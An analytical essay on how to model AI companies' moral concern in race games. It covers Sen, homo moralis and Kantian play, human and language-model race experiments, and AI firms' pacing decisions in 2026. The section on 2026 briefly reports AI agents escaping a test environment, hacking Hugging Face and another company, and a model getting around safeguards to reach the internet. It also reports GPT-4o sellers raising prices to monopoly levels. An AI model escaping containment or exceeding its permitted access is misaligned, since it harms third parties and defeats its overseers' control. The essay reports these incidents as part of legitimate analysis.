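In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, you have sympathy. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you have commitment. Sen considered acting from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because your own feelings are at stake. Commitment can mean choosing an option that you expect to leave you worse off than another you could choose.

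Sen's argument is strongest against economists who use a single ranking to describe a person's welfare, preferences and choices. It is weaker against a payoff that records preferences regardless of the reasons for them. A developer that gives up profit to protect strangers can have an ordinary concern weight even if it gets no satisfaction from protecting them. In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen went further and argued that people may follow a rule without trying to advance their own goals. It is harder to see how a payoff could represent such behaviour.

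The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma with gains of 3, 5, 0 and 1. Suppose two developers still prefer 5 to 3 but have agreed to act as if they ranked joint restraint highest. Both get 3 instead of 1, so they do better even by their actual preferences. Sen made this point in *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974). A modeller who inferred their payoffs from this behaviour might conclude that defecting alone was worth less than 3 to them. The resulting model would predict their restraint correctly but leave out their temptation to defect.

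*Rational Fools* suggests representing such people with a ranking of rankings. Someone can have one set of preferences and think it would be morally better to act on another. A company's leaders might want to win, for example, while thinking they ought to act as if they didn't mind who won.

Daniel Hausman objected in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005) that economists should understand a preference as a ranking that already takes everything into account, including commitments. On that view, someone who keeps a promise isn't choosing against their preferences. In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), Philip Pettit accepted that commitments can change people's goals but doubted that people can act intentionally on goals that aren't their own. These are good reasons to think a payoff can include commitment, but a modeller still has to work out what the payoff should be when the commitment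 depends on who acts, what they promised and what else they could have done.

### Writing the rule into the outcomes

Philosophers can handle this by counting whether a rule was followed or broken as part of the outcome, a method called consequentializing. "A catastrophe happened" and "a catastrophe happened after we broke our pledge" are then different outcomes, and the developer can rank the second lower. In *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), James Dreier argued that a ranking of outcomes can represent rules this way if the ranking differs from person to person.

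Suppose a developer could prevent two rivals from breaking their pledges by breaking its own. If it considers all broken pledges equally bad, it should break its own, which a side constraint forbids. To follow the constraint, the developer has to rank its own breach as worse than the two rivals' breaches together. If breaking its pledge now would prevent two later breaches of its own, it also has to rank the breach now as worse than the two later ones together.

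Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) gives a general recipe for ranking outcomes by the same considerations that a moral theory uses to judge acts right or wrong. The right act then leads to the best available outcome.

The philosopher Campbell Brown pointed out in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some moral theories can't be restated as a rule of choosing the best available outcome. For example, some theories allow dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. Suppose a company has promised its customers that it will keep a system running and promised a regulator that it will shut the system down. Under such a theory, both choices might be wrong. Under the rule, at least one must be permitted, because one of the two outcomes must rank at least as high as the other.

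In *Modelling the Moral Dimension of Decisions* (2010), Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele found that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of rule-based ethics, though others fit less easily. They also warned that a model may identify the right act but leave out the agent's reasons for choosing it. For example, a company that keeps its pledge out of duty might look the same as one that keeps it to protect its reputation, but if both could break the pledge secretly, only the first would still have its reason to keep it.

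Consequentializing lets modellers keep the usual methods. Once breaking a pledge lowers the developer's payoff, modellers can look for Nash equilibria and work out how rivals would respond. Consequentializing also works for a rule that the developer follows absolutely, provided the developer knows for certain which acts the rule forbids. When the rule requires "adequate" safeguards, the developer may be unsure whether it is complying, and giving compliance absolute priority then violates the continuity condition again.

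However, the model may then no longer predict anything. If a company refuses to release a system in March but releases the same system in May, the modeller can treat "release in March" as a worse outcome than "release in May". Any record of behaviour would fit a model that allows this. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed distinguishing outcomes only when they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. This excludes arbitrary differences such as the month but allows the modeller to count a rival's release in April.

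The gambles used to measure payoffs also become harder to imagine as descriptions of outcomes include more about how those outcomes came about. For example, a modeller might need to know how a developer ranks a coin toss between "we chose to break our pledge" and "we kept it", but if the coin decides, the developer hasn't chosen to break the pledge.

The model regains some predictive power if the modeller fixes the form of the penalty for breaking the pledge in advance. In the Tan example, if the penalty is a constant 10, the developer deploys first only when the prize exceeds 13.75. This model would be wrong if a developer broke the pledge for a prize of 10 and kept it for a prize of 30.

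### Homo moralis

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a more restrictive way of including a moral rule in *Homo Moralis* (2013). Their players care partly about what they would gain if others acted as they do. In a game with two players, the payoff is:

(1 − *k*) × own gain, given what the other does + *k* × own gain if the other did the same

The weight *k* runs from 0 to 1. A player with *k* = 0 is selfish, and a player with *k* = 1 chooses whatever would be best for itself if both players did it. The second term does not include the other player's welfare. It represents a player who asks "what if everyone did that?", as in Immanuel Kant's ethics.

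In the prisoner's dilemma with gains of 3, 5, 0 and 1, cooperating with a defector is worth 3*k* to homo moralis and defecting is worth 1, so the player cooperates if *k* is at least 1/3. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*, so the player cooperates if *k* is at least 1/2. The altruist's thresholds in this game were 1/4 and 2/3. Like the altruist, a homo moralis player who cooperates with cooperators also cooperates with defectors.

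Homo moralis can behave very differently from an altruist in a race. In the Tan example with a prize of 10, a player who is certain that its rival will rush to deploy gets −16.5 on average by rushing too and −20 by holding back. Holding back would bring 0 if both did it, so Homo moralis values it at −20(1 − *k*) and holds back if *k* is above 0.175. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, any *k* above 0.0175 is enough. A player who compares only the actual consequences rushes at either size of loss, because it can't stop the rival.

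At a prize of 30, the same game is a prisoner's dilemma for selfish players. A *k* between about 0.26 and 0.58 turns it into a coordination game, in which the player holds back only if its rival does. So a player with a *k* of 0.4 holds back unconditionally at the smaller prize, but only conditionally at the larger one.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates the same two considerations. Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For models that could help skilled groups make new biological weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. In its own plans, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones. A developer with a high *k* would move its own plans closer to the industry recommendations even if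 nobody else did.

Such a developer could make the world more dangerous. Suppose the rival in the first example has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the player's own chance is still 20%. If both rush, the average risk is 25%. A player with a *k* of 0.3 holds back, which raises the risk to the rival's 30%. The player holds back because it gives weight to what would happen if the rival did the same, even though it knows the rival won't.

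The result also depends on how the modeller describes the act. "Deploy before the rival" is a bad policy for everyone to follow, but "deploy if your system is the safest" might be a good one. Several developers could each believe that it applied to them. Alger and Weibull handle unequal positions by letting each player consider a plan that covers both. A leader would ask what it would want leaders and laggards to do if it could have been either. This is a reasonable solution, but it assumes that players accept reasoning as if they could have been in either position.

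Alger and Weibull derive *k* from evolution. In their model, where players don't know each other's preferences, natural selection favours a *k* equal to the degree of assortativity, or how much more often players meet others of their own type than they would by chance. If players meet at random, selection favours selfishness. Leading AI companies can't choose their competitors, so this gives little reason to expect a high *k* among them. Human evolution may have given their leaders moral values anyway, but competition between companies wouldn't necessarily preserve those values.

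### Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer keeps players' preferences the same but changes how they choose. In *How We Cooperate* (2019), he contrasts Nash players, who ask what is best for them given what others do, with Kantian players, who ask what they would like everyone to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two Kantian players both cooperate, even if they are entirely selfish, because each prefers the 3 from mutual cooperation to the 1 from mutual defection.

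Kantian behaviour could make a race safe without any change in payoffs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when µ = 1 and enmity is 1, two teams that know nothing about capabilities each choose a safety level of 1/2 in the Nash equilibrium and expect a payoff of 1/4. If both choose the same safety level *s*, each expects *s*/2, so Kantian teams, which choose the level they would want both to choose, pick full safety and expect 1/2. A modeller who assumed Nash behaviour and saw two fully careful teams would conclude that their enmity was at most 1/2, when it is actually 1, meaning that each team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

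In games like these, where both players have the same options and gains, Roemer's players make the same choices as homo moralis with *k* = 1. But Roemer's payoffs still measure what the players want for themselves, so a modeller can use them to calculate how much each player gains from cooperation, whereas Alger and Weibull's payoffs combine material gains with a moral judgement.

Roemer's approach is less convincing when players can't trust each other. A Kantian player who meets a Nash player in the prisoner's dilemma gets 0 while the other gets 5. Roemer argues that people reason as Kantians when they see themselves as in the same situation and trust others to reason likewise. Without that trust, a developer has no obvious reason to choose as if its rival's decision would match its own. The modeller also has to explain which players are Kantian and when they stop being so. If the only evidence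 that players are Kantian is that they cooperated, the theory has the same weakness as a concern weight inferred from a company's restraint.

Roemer extends the idea to unequal players by asking whether any of them would want everyone to change their actions by the same proportion or, in another version, by the same amount. Suppose one developer advances at a speed of 10 and another at 4. If both slow by a fifth, their speeds become 8 and 3.2. If both slow by 2, their speeds become 8 and 2. The leader slows by 2 in both cases, but the follower slows by 0.8 in the first and 2 in the second. Two unequal developers would have to agree on which rule counts as doing the same thing before they could use Kantian reasoning to pace a race.

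## People and language models playing a race game

In an experiment, researchers can set the material payoffs of a race and compare players' choices with those the payoffs predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned Han and colleagues' evolutionary race model into a game for pairs of people. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then gave the same game to language models.

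### The rules and the selfish prediction

Each player runs a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then see what the other did. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also earns points:

| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

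The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 points, or each gets 50 if they are level.

Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out all its points, including the prize. If it always played Unsafe, its chance of a setback is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, and if it played Unsafe half the time, the chance is half as large. A company that finishes behind keeps its points, however often it played Unsafe.

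For players who make the same choice in every round, the average totals are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

In the 10% version, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. The 60% and 90% versions are coordination games. If these were the only two plans, a selfish player in the 60% version would play Safe when it thought its rival was at least 68% likely to do so. In the 90% version, a 3% chance would be enough.

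Players can also respond to each other, so Fernández Domingos and Han added two plans that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these plans included, always playing Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival who starts with Unsafe and then copies Safe wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single Unsafe choice carries a risk of only 10%.

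At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium plans start with Unsafe, and two players who follow them play Unsafe throughout. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four plans is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other. This plan also does well against a rival that always plays Unsafe, because the copier stays half a step behind and never faces the setback. In a nine-round race against that rival, the copier keeps 16.6 points, while a player who plays Unsafe from the start averages 6.8.

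### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment: 97 in the 10% version, 104 in the 60% version and 139 in the 90% version. The prize of 100 points was worth £2. From the second round on, people played Safe 36% of the time in the 10% version and 44% of the time in each of the other two.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered the prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference, although the selfish payoffs differ drastically between the two. They added the 10% version after seeing how people had played. People took more risks in that version than in the others, but the difference was not significant once the analysis controlled for other factors.

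People responded more clearly to their opponents. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step further ahead they were. This estimate was barely significant, and only when the regression included the player's first choice. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the same regression implies that the player who was ahead was slightly more likely to choose it again.

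The researchers looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed. They also caution that the regressions don't show what caused a choice, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

### How language models played

Pham and colleagues tested seven models, each playing against itself. The table shows how often people and models played Safe. Its figures for people at each risk level exclude the first round.

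| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% | All versions, first five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 88% | 85% | 86% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | – | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Near 0% | – | Near 100% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 42% | 50% | 43% | 46% |
| People | 36% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 28% | 46% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 29% | 37% | 17–27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 20% | 30% | 17% |
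| Evolutionary model with strong selection | 1% | 2% | 98% | – |

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe when the risk was low and Safe when it was high. A selfish player that trusted its rival would do the same, so this caution doesn't require concern for others. GPT-5-nano's play is harder to explain, because it usually played Safe even at a 10% risk, where Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does.

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but an average doesn't show how much people varied. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into 11 types, and people produced all 11. Three of those types covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences.

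They also ran races among three, four and five copies of the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Safe 84%, 73% and 78% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 16%, 13% and 16%. These figures don't isolate the effect of having more rivals, because the payoffs change too. Companies that all play Safe split a benefit of 4 points per round and each pay 1 for precautions, so each earns 0.33 with three companies, breaks even with four and loses 0.2 with five.

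A model may also choose an action without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for the current round, its rate of Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, so some of the apparent caution may have been a failure to calculate.

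### Which motives the game can reveal

In this game, a setback takes points only from the company that took the risks. A player can therefore choose Safe purely to protect its own earnings.

Even concern for the rival would seldom change the best choice. Suppose players always play Safe or always play Unsafe, and one of them gives its rival's points a weight *a*. In the 10% version, Unsafe remains the best reply to a rival that always plays Safe unless *a* is above about 0.94. In the 60% version, no weight below 1 changes the best reply to either rival. Moderate altruism matters only in the 90% version, where a weight above 0.26 makes Safe the best reply to a rival that always plays Unsafe. The game is therefore a better test of caution and rivalry than of altruism.

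Players also have values that the experimenters didn't put into the payoffs. Someone might enjoy winning, resent a rival who gets ahead, or feel that a responsible company shouldn't choose an option labelled "Unsafe". With £2 at stake, such feelings could easily outweigh the money. A version in which a setback took money from a charity would test safety concern more directly, especially if the company that caused the setback lost nothing itself.

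Attitudes to risk are another possible explanation. Before the race, participants chose among six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss for 2 or 70, but their choices didn't predict how safely they played. The language models were told how willing their company's executive was to take risks, and changing this description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A measured "preference" may therefore come from the instructions as much as from the model.

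### Estimating concern from choices

Economists usually estimate how much people care about others by fitting a payoff function to many small decisions. A standard choice comes from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For two players, their function is:

payoff = own gain − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

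Here α measures envy and β measures guilt. Suppose a player can keep 10 and leave the other with nothing, or give both 5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 10β, so the player shares if β is above 0.5. If the player can instead keep 10 and leave the other with 2, or give both 8, it shares if β is above 0.25. A player who shares only in the second case has a β between 0.25 and 0.5. Envy can be measured by letting players reject an unequal offer, which leaves both with nothing. Accepting 2 while the other gets 8 is worth 2 − 6α, so a player who prefers to reject that offer has an α above 1/3.

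Real choices aren't perfectly consistent, so researchers assume that a player usually picks the option with the higher payoff. They then look for the values of α and β that make the observed choices most likely. The assumption about errors matters because a player who shares in the first example half the time may have a β of exactly 0.5 or may be choosing at random. To tell the two apart, researchers can change how much the player gives up by sharing and see whether the choices change. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates altruism, aversion to inequality, precision and random lapses together for this reason. Its tests include gifts to a non-profit, which come closer to measuring concern for third parties.

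Fehr and Schmidt's function can also represent a player whose values lead them to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which the simple altruist's payoff could not. In the prisoner's dilemma with gains of 3, 5, 0 and 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5β, so a player cooperates if β is at least 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so the player always defects.

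Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, report estimates for the language model GPT-4o, which played 50 sessions of 18 scenarios based on three standard games and stated what it expected the other player to do. Its guilt parameter was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its envy parameter was 0.18, close to the human 0.16. Its weight on the "what if everyone did that?" reasoning of homo moralis was indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.10 for people. Taken literally, the guilt estimates mean that GPT-4o would cooperate with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma above, while a person with the average human guilt parameter would defect.

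However, GPT-4o's choices barely changed when the payoffs did and had little to do with its stated beliefs. Chen, Hansen and Lu call such models "nice but naïve". This makes the guilt estimate hard to interpret, because a player that cooperates regardless of the payoffs isn't weighing its own gain against inequality. The function may summarise the average choice well but still predict badly when the payoffs change.

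Researchers can check the method by training a model, because they then know which values they tried to instil. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o on choices calculated from either a selfish payoff or that of homo moralis. When they estimated the parameters again, the estimates had moved towards the function used in training, and the models' choices fitted their stated beliefs better.

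Other estimates are less convincing. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an envy of 0.454 and a guilt of 0.542 for the model Gemma, which accepted any positive offer. Under the usual formula, a player with that much envy would reject offers below about 24% of the total, so the estimate doesn't match the behaviour. The paper also describes guilt above envy as the reverse of the human pattern, but guilt is also higher than envy in the human averages that Chen, Hansen and Lu use.

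Researchers can mistake several other things for altruism:

- A selfish player in the 60% race may choose Safe because it expects its rival to do so.
- A risk-averse player may choose Safe to protect its own points. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found risk aversion in every model it tested.
- A player may look as if it is returning a favour when both players are responding to the same risk. In the race game, Claude Opus 5 nearly always made the same choice as its opponent, but the opponent was a copy facing the same risk.

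Cooperation with a rival can even harm others, such as customers. In a pricing simulation that Chen, Hansen and Lu describe, two GPT-4o sellers gradually raised their prices to the monopoly level, and sometimes above it, when instructed not to undermine profits.

### When the stakes are described as catastrophic

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 stories with much higher stakes, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each story is structured as a simple two-player game. The models chose the action that was best for the two players together in 61% of cases overall. They did so in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, with rates of 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 59% for GPT-5.2 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

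The models cooperated much less without the stories. When the researchers showed them only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models defected 91% of the time on average. Something in the stories besides the payoffs was therefore making many of them cooperate. It may have been concern for the people who would be harmed, but the models may also have expected more cooperation from the other side or have learned what a responsible answer sounds like. No real person would suffer if they chose badly. The benchmark's measure of a good outcome counts only the two players' payoffs, so it wouldn't penalise two companies for cooperating against the public.

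### Whether the results transfer to company boards

None of these studies tested directors or executives, and the numbers from them shouldn't be used as concern weights in a model of an AI company. People in the race experiment had two minutes for each choice and couldn't talk to their rival. A board can take advice, negotiate with competitors and reconsider. It also answers to investors and regulators, and its decisions could harm the public. Its members may have joined the company because of their views on safety, which would make them unlike a general sample of online participants.

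The tendency to copy an opponent's last move is the finding most worth testing on companies, because it also appears in many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It suggests that a modeller should let a board's caution depend on what rival companies have just done, though only evidence from companies can show how strong that effect is. The language-model results would be more directly relevant if a company let a model make such decisions. Even then, the company would have to test the version and instructions it planned to use, since a single sentence about an executive's appetite for risk could make a cautious model reckless.

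## What the companies' conduct in 2026 reveals about their values

In the second half of 2026, several AI companies had to decide whether to slow down. Researchers can't run controlled experiments on the companies' boards, but they can study these decisions, which involved far more money than a laboratory game. The decisions are harder to interpret than the results of such a game, because outsiders don't know the companies' payoffs or what each company believed about its rivals.

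### Calls for pacing, and pauses

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. When the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about the letter a few days later, it had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a statement in which OpenAI supported the aim but expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future".

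Three weeks later, OpenAI slowed down its own work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays, and that extra monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered.

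Meta was speeding up its AI development while OpenAI slowed down, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, although one of Meta's models had also hacked another company.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI then made the same promise. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman wrote on 14 September that humans could lose control of the future to AI, or that power could end up with a single person or company.

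Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

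### What three kinds of developer would do

Suppose one developer cares only about profit, a second also fears for its own survival, and a third cares about profit and about harm to other people. All three could have done most of what the companies did in 2026:

| Act | Profit only | Profit and fear for itself | Profit and concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling for rules that bind everyone | Yes, if the rules end a costly race | Yes, if they make the developer safer | Yes, if they make the public safer |
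| Pausing alone | Yes, if the pause prevents lawsuits, theft or harsher regulation | Yes, if it lowers the danger to the developer | Yes, if it lowers the total danger |
| Continuing to race | Yes, if racing pays | Yes, if rivals would race anyway | Yes, if the developer thinks it is safer than its rivals |
| Accepting a lasting loss to prevent harm that falls only on others | No | No | Yes |

The calls for rules are the weakest evidence of concern for others. In the prisoner's dilemma with gains of 3, 5, 0 and 1, a selfish player would vote for a law that forced both players to cooperate, because each would then gain 3 instead of 1. Signing a letter that supports such a law therefore shows only that the signatory prefers joint restraint to a race. IFP, an American think tank, points out that the July letter is vague enough to fit many policies, so different signatories may have wanted different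 laws.

Bueno de Mesquita applied this reasoning to AI companies after studying a race in which firms can gain from shared limits. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, he says calls for industry-wide rules need not come only from "public-minded restraint", because such rules reduce the pressure on each firm to give up safety. The companies' leaders have said much the same. Altman called pacing "in everyone's interest", and Amodei argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

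The terms of Amodei's proposal count somewhat against the view that he was seeking protection for Anthropic. His rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, whereas a company trying to keep out small competitors would want the rules to apply to them. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a new law to protect companies from being sued. But these terms place no burden on Anthropic until a legislature adopts them, and they might even help it if its rivals found them harder to meet.

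A pause that a company takes alone is better evidence, because the company pays for it immediately. But OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, and one of those failures had harmed another company. Suppose a pause costs 10, and another serious incident would cost 200 in damages, lost customers and new regulation. The pause is profitable if it lowers the chance of such an incident by more than 5 percentage points.

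Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, since Amodei says no incident or credible sign of one prompted it. But the delay could still serve the company's interests. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that training produces. Even a company that cared only about profit would want to protect the weights, because a thief who copied them would have the model without paying to train it.

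### The identification problem

Economists call this an identification problem: several combinations of values and beliefs predict the same act, so the act alone can't show which combination is correct. Suppose a pause again costs a company 10. This time, a catastrophe would cost the company 200 and do 1,000,000 of harm to others, to which the company gives a concern weight of *c*. It pauses if:

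reduction in risk × (200 + *c* × 1,000,000) ≥ 10

| Reduction in risk the company expects from pausing | Smallest *c* at which it pauses |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.0098 |
| None, because a rival would do the same thing anyway | No value is large enough |

A pause could come from a selfish company that thinks pausing is very effective or from a concerned company that thinks it helps only a little. A company that doesn't pause may be indifferent to other people or may expect a pause to achieve nothing.

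As in the earlier examples of joining a race, a company may keep developing AI out of concern for safety if it expects a worse outcome from its rivals. In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's delay, one commenter imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Another guesses that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first under his leadership. Neither commenter can know what Amodei believes, and a modeller would estimate his concern differently depending on which guess they used.

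In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argued that the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI for repression at home and for military power, and that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures. It recommended tighter controls on chip exports, which it thought could help secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A company that held these beliefs and cared about the world would want to stay ahead and would support export controls, but so would a company that wanted to weaken its Chinese competitors.

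To separate values from beliefs, a modeller needs evidence of the beliefs that predates the decision, such as internal risk estimates. Seeing how a company responds when only one thing changes would also help. If a new law capped the company's liability for disasters and it then took fewer precautions, fear of lawsuits must have motivated some of its earlier caution.

### Which observations would separate the motives

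Restraint is most revealing when it has these features:

- It is secret, so the company can't expect praise, recruits or lenient regulators in return.
- It costs a lot, even after counting savings from fewer lawsuits and thefts.
- Rivals don't match it, so it can't be part of a profitable exchange of restraint. (Fudenberg and Koh showed that firms which care only about profit may pace together.)
- No law requires it, and the company doesn't expect one to.
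- The harm it prevents would fall on other people. Without this feature, a company that feared only for itself might do the same.

Secret restraint is hard for researchers to study, because a company gains a reputation for it as soon as it tells anyone. The best evidence would come from people with no reason to flatter the company, such as former employees, or from documents disclosed in court.

Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back the first version of Claude comes fairly close. The company did not describe it publicly until 2023, and rivals soon showed that the market for such a product was large. However, Anthropic may not have known how much money it was giving up, because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022.

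Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is a public example. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The refusal hurt the company, rivals did not match it, and the government was pressing for the opposite. The harm from the uses it refused would also have fallen mostly on other people. But Anthropic may have expected the refusal to attract staff and customers, and refusing to assist with surveillance doesn't show how much the company would give up to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

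The six-week delay is weaker evidence because Anthropic announced it and OpenAI had already paused some of its own training. The delay's effect on Anthropic's competitive position is also uncertain. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which offsets some of the delay. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Records of when Anthropic had planned to start training would be better evidence than either argument.

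We can also compare what a company does alone with what it wants everyone to do. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, while Amodei proposes a legal minimum that would start at 60 to 90 days. The two rules don't cover exactly the same models, but the difference suggests how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals were bound too. This doesn't make the proposal insincere, since a developer that cared about the outcome could reasonably fear that waiting 90 days alone would let someone less careful take the lead. But the difference does suggest that, given its beliefs, Anthropic was not willing to accept the disadvantage of waiting longer by itself.

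### Does a company have one payoff function?

The models in earlier sections treat a company as a single player with consistent preferences. A real company's decisions depend on founders, directors, investors and employees who may disagree, and even a simple vote among them can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose three groups have equal votes on whether to release a risky model now, delay it for six weeks or cancel it:

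| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Release | Delay | Cancel |
| Founders | Delay | Cancel | Release |
| Safety staff | Cancel | Release | Delay |

The safety staff rank a delay last because they think six weeks would only make the release look responsible. Investors and safety staff outvote the founders and choose release over delay. Investors and founders prefer delay to cancellation, and founders and safety staff prefer cancellation to release. The company's preferences therefore form a cycle, which violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, although each group's own ranking is consistent. No payoff function can represent these votes, and the result may depend on which two options the company votes on first.

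The companies' leaders and staff disagree. Altman and Brockman both think handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that they differ on the risks and safeguards. At Anthropic, Lotz writes, some employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems, while Amodei rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI and disputes Axios' reporting on the subject. They disagree about what counts as a catastrophe as well as how much weight to give it. If AI took control peacefully and treated people well, some of them might consider it a success and others the disaster they were trying to prevent.

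A company's staff and owners also change, so an estimate of its concern can go out of date. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Anthropic gained a large new group of owners when it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November.

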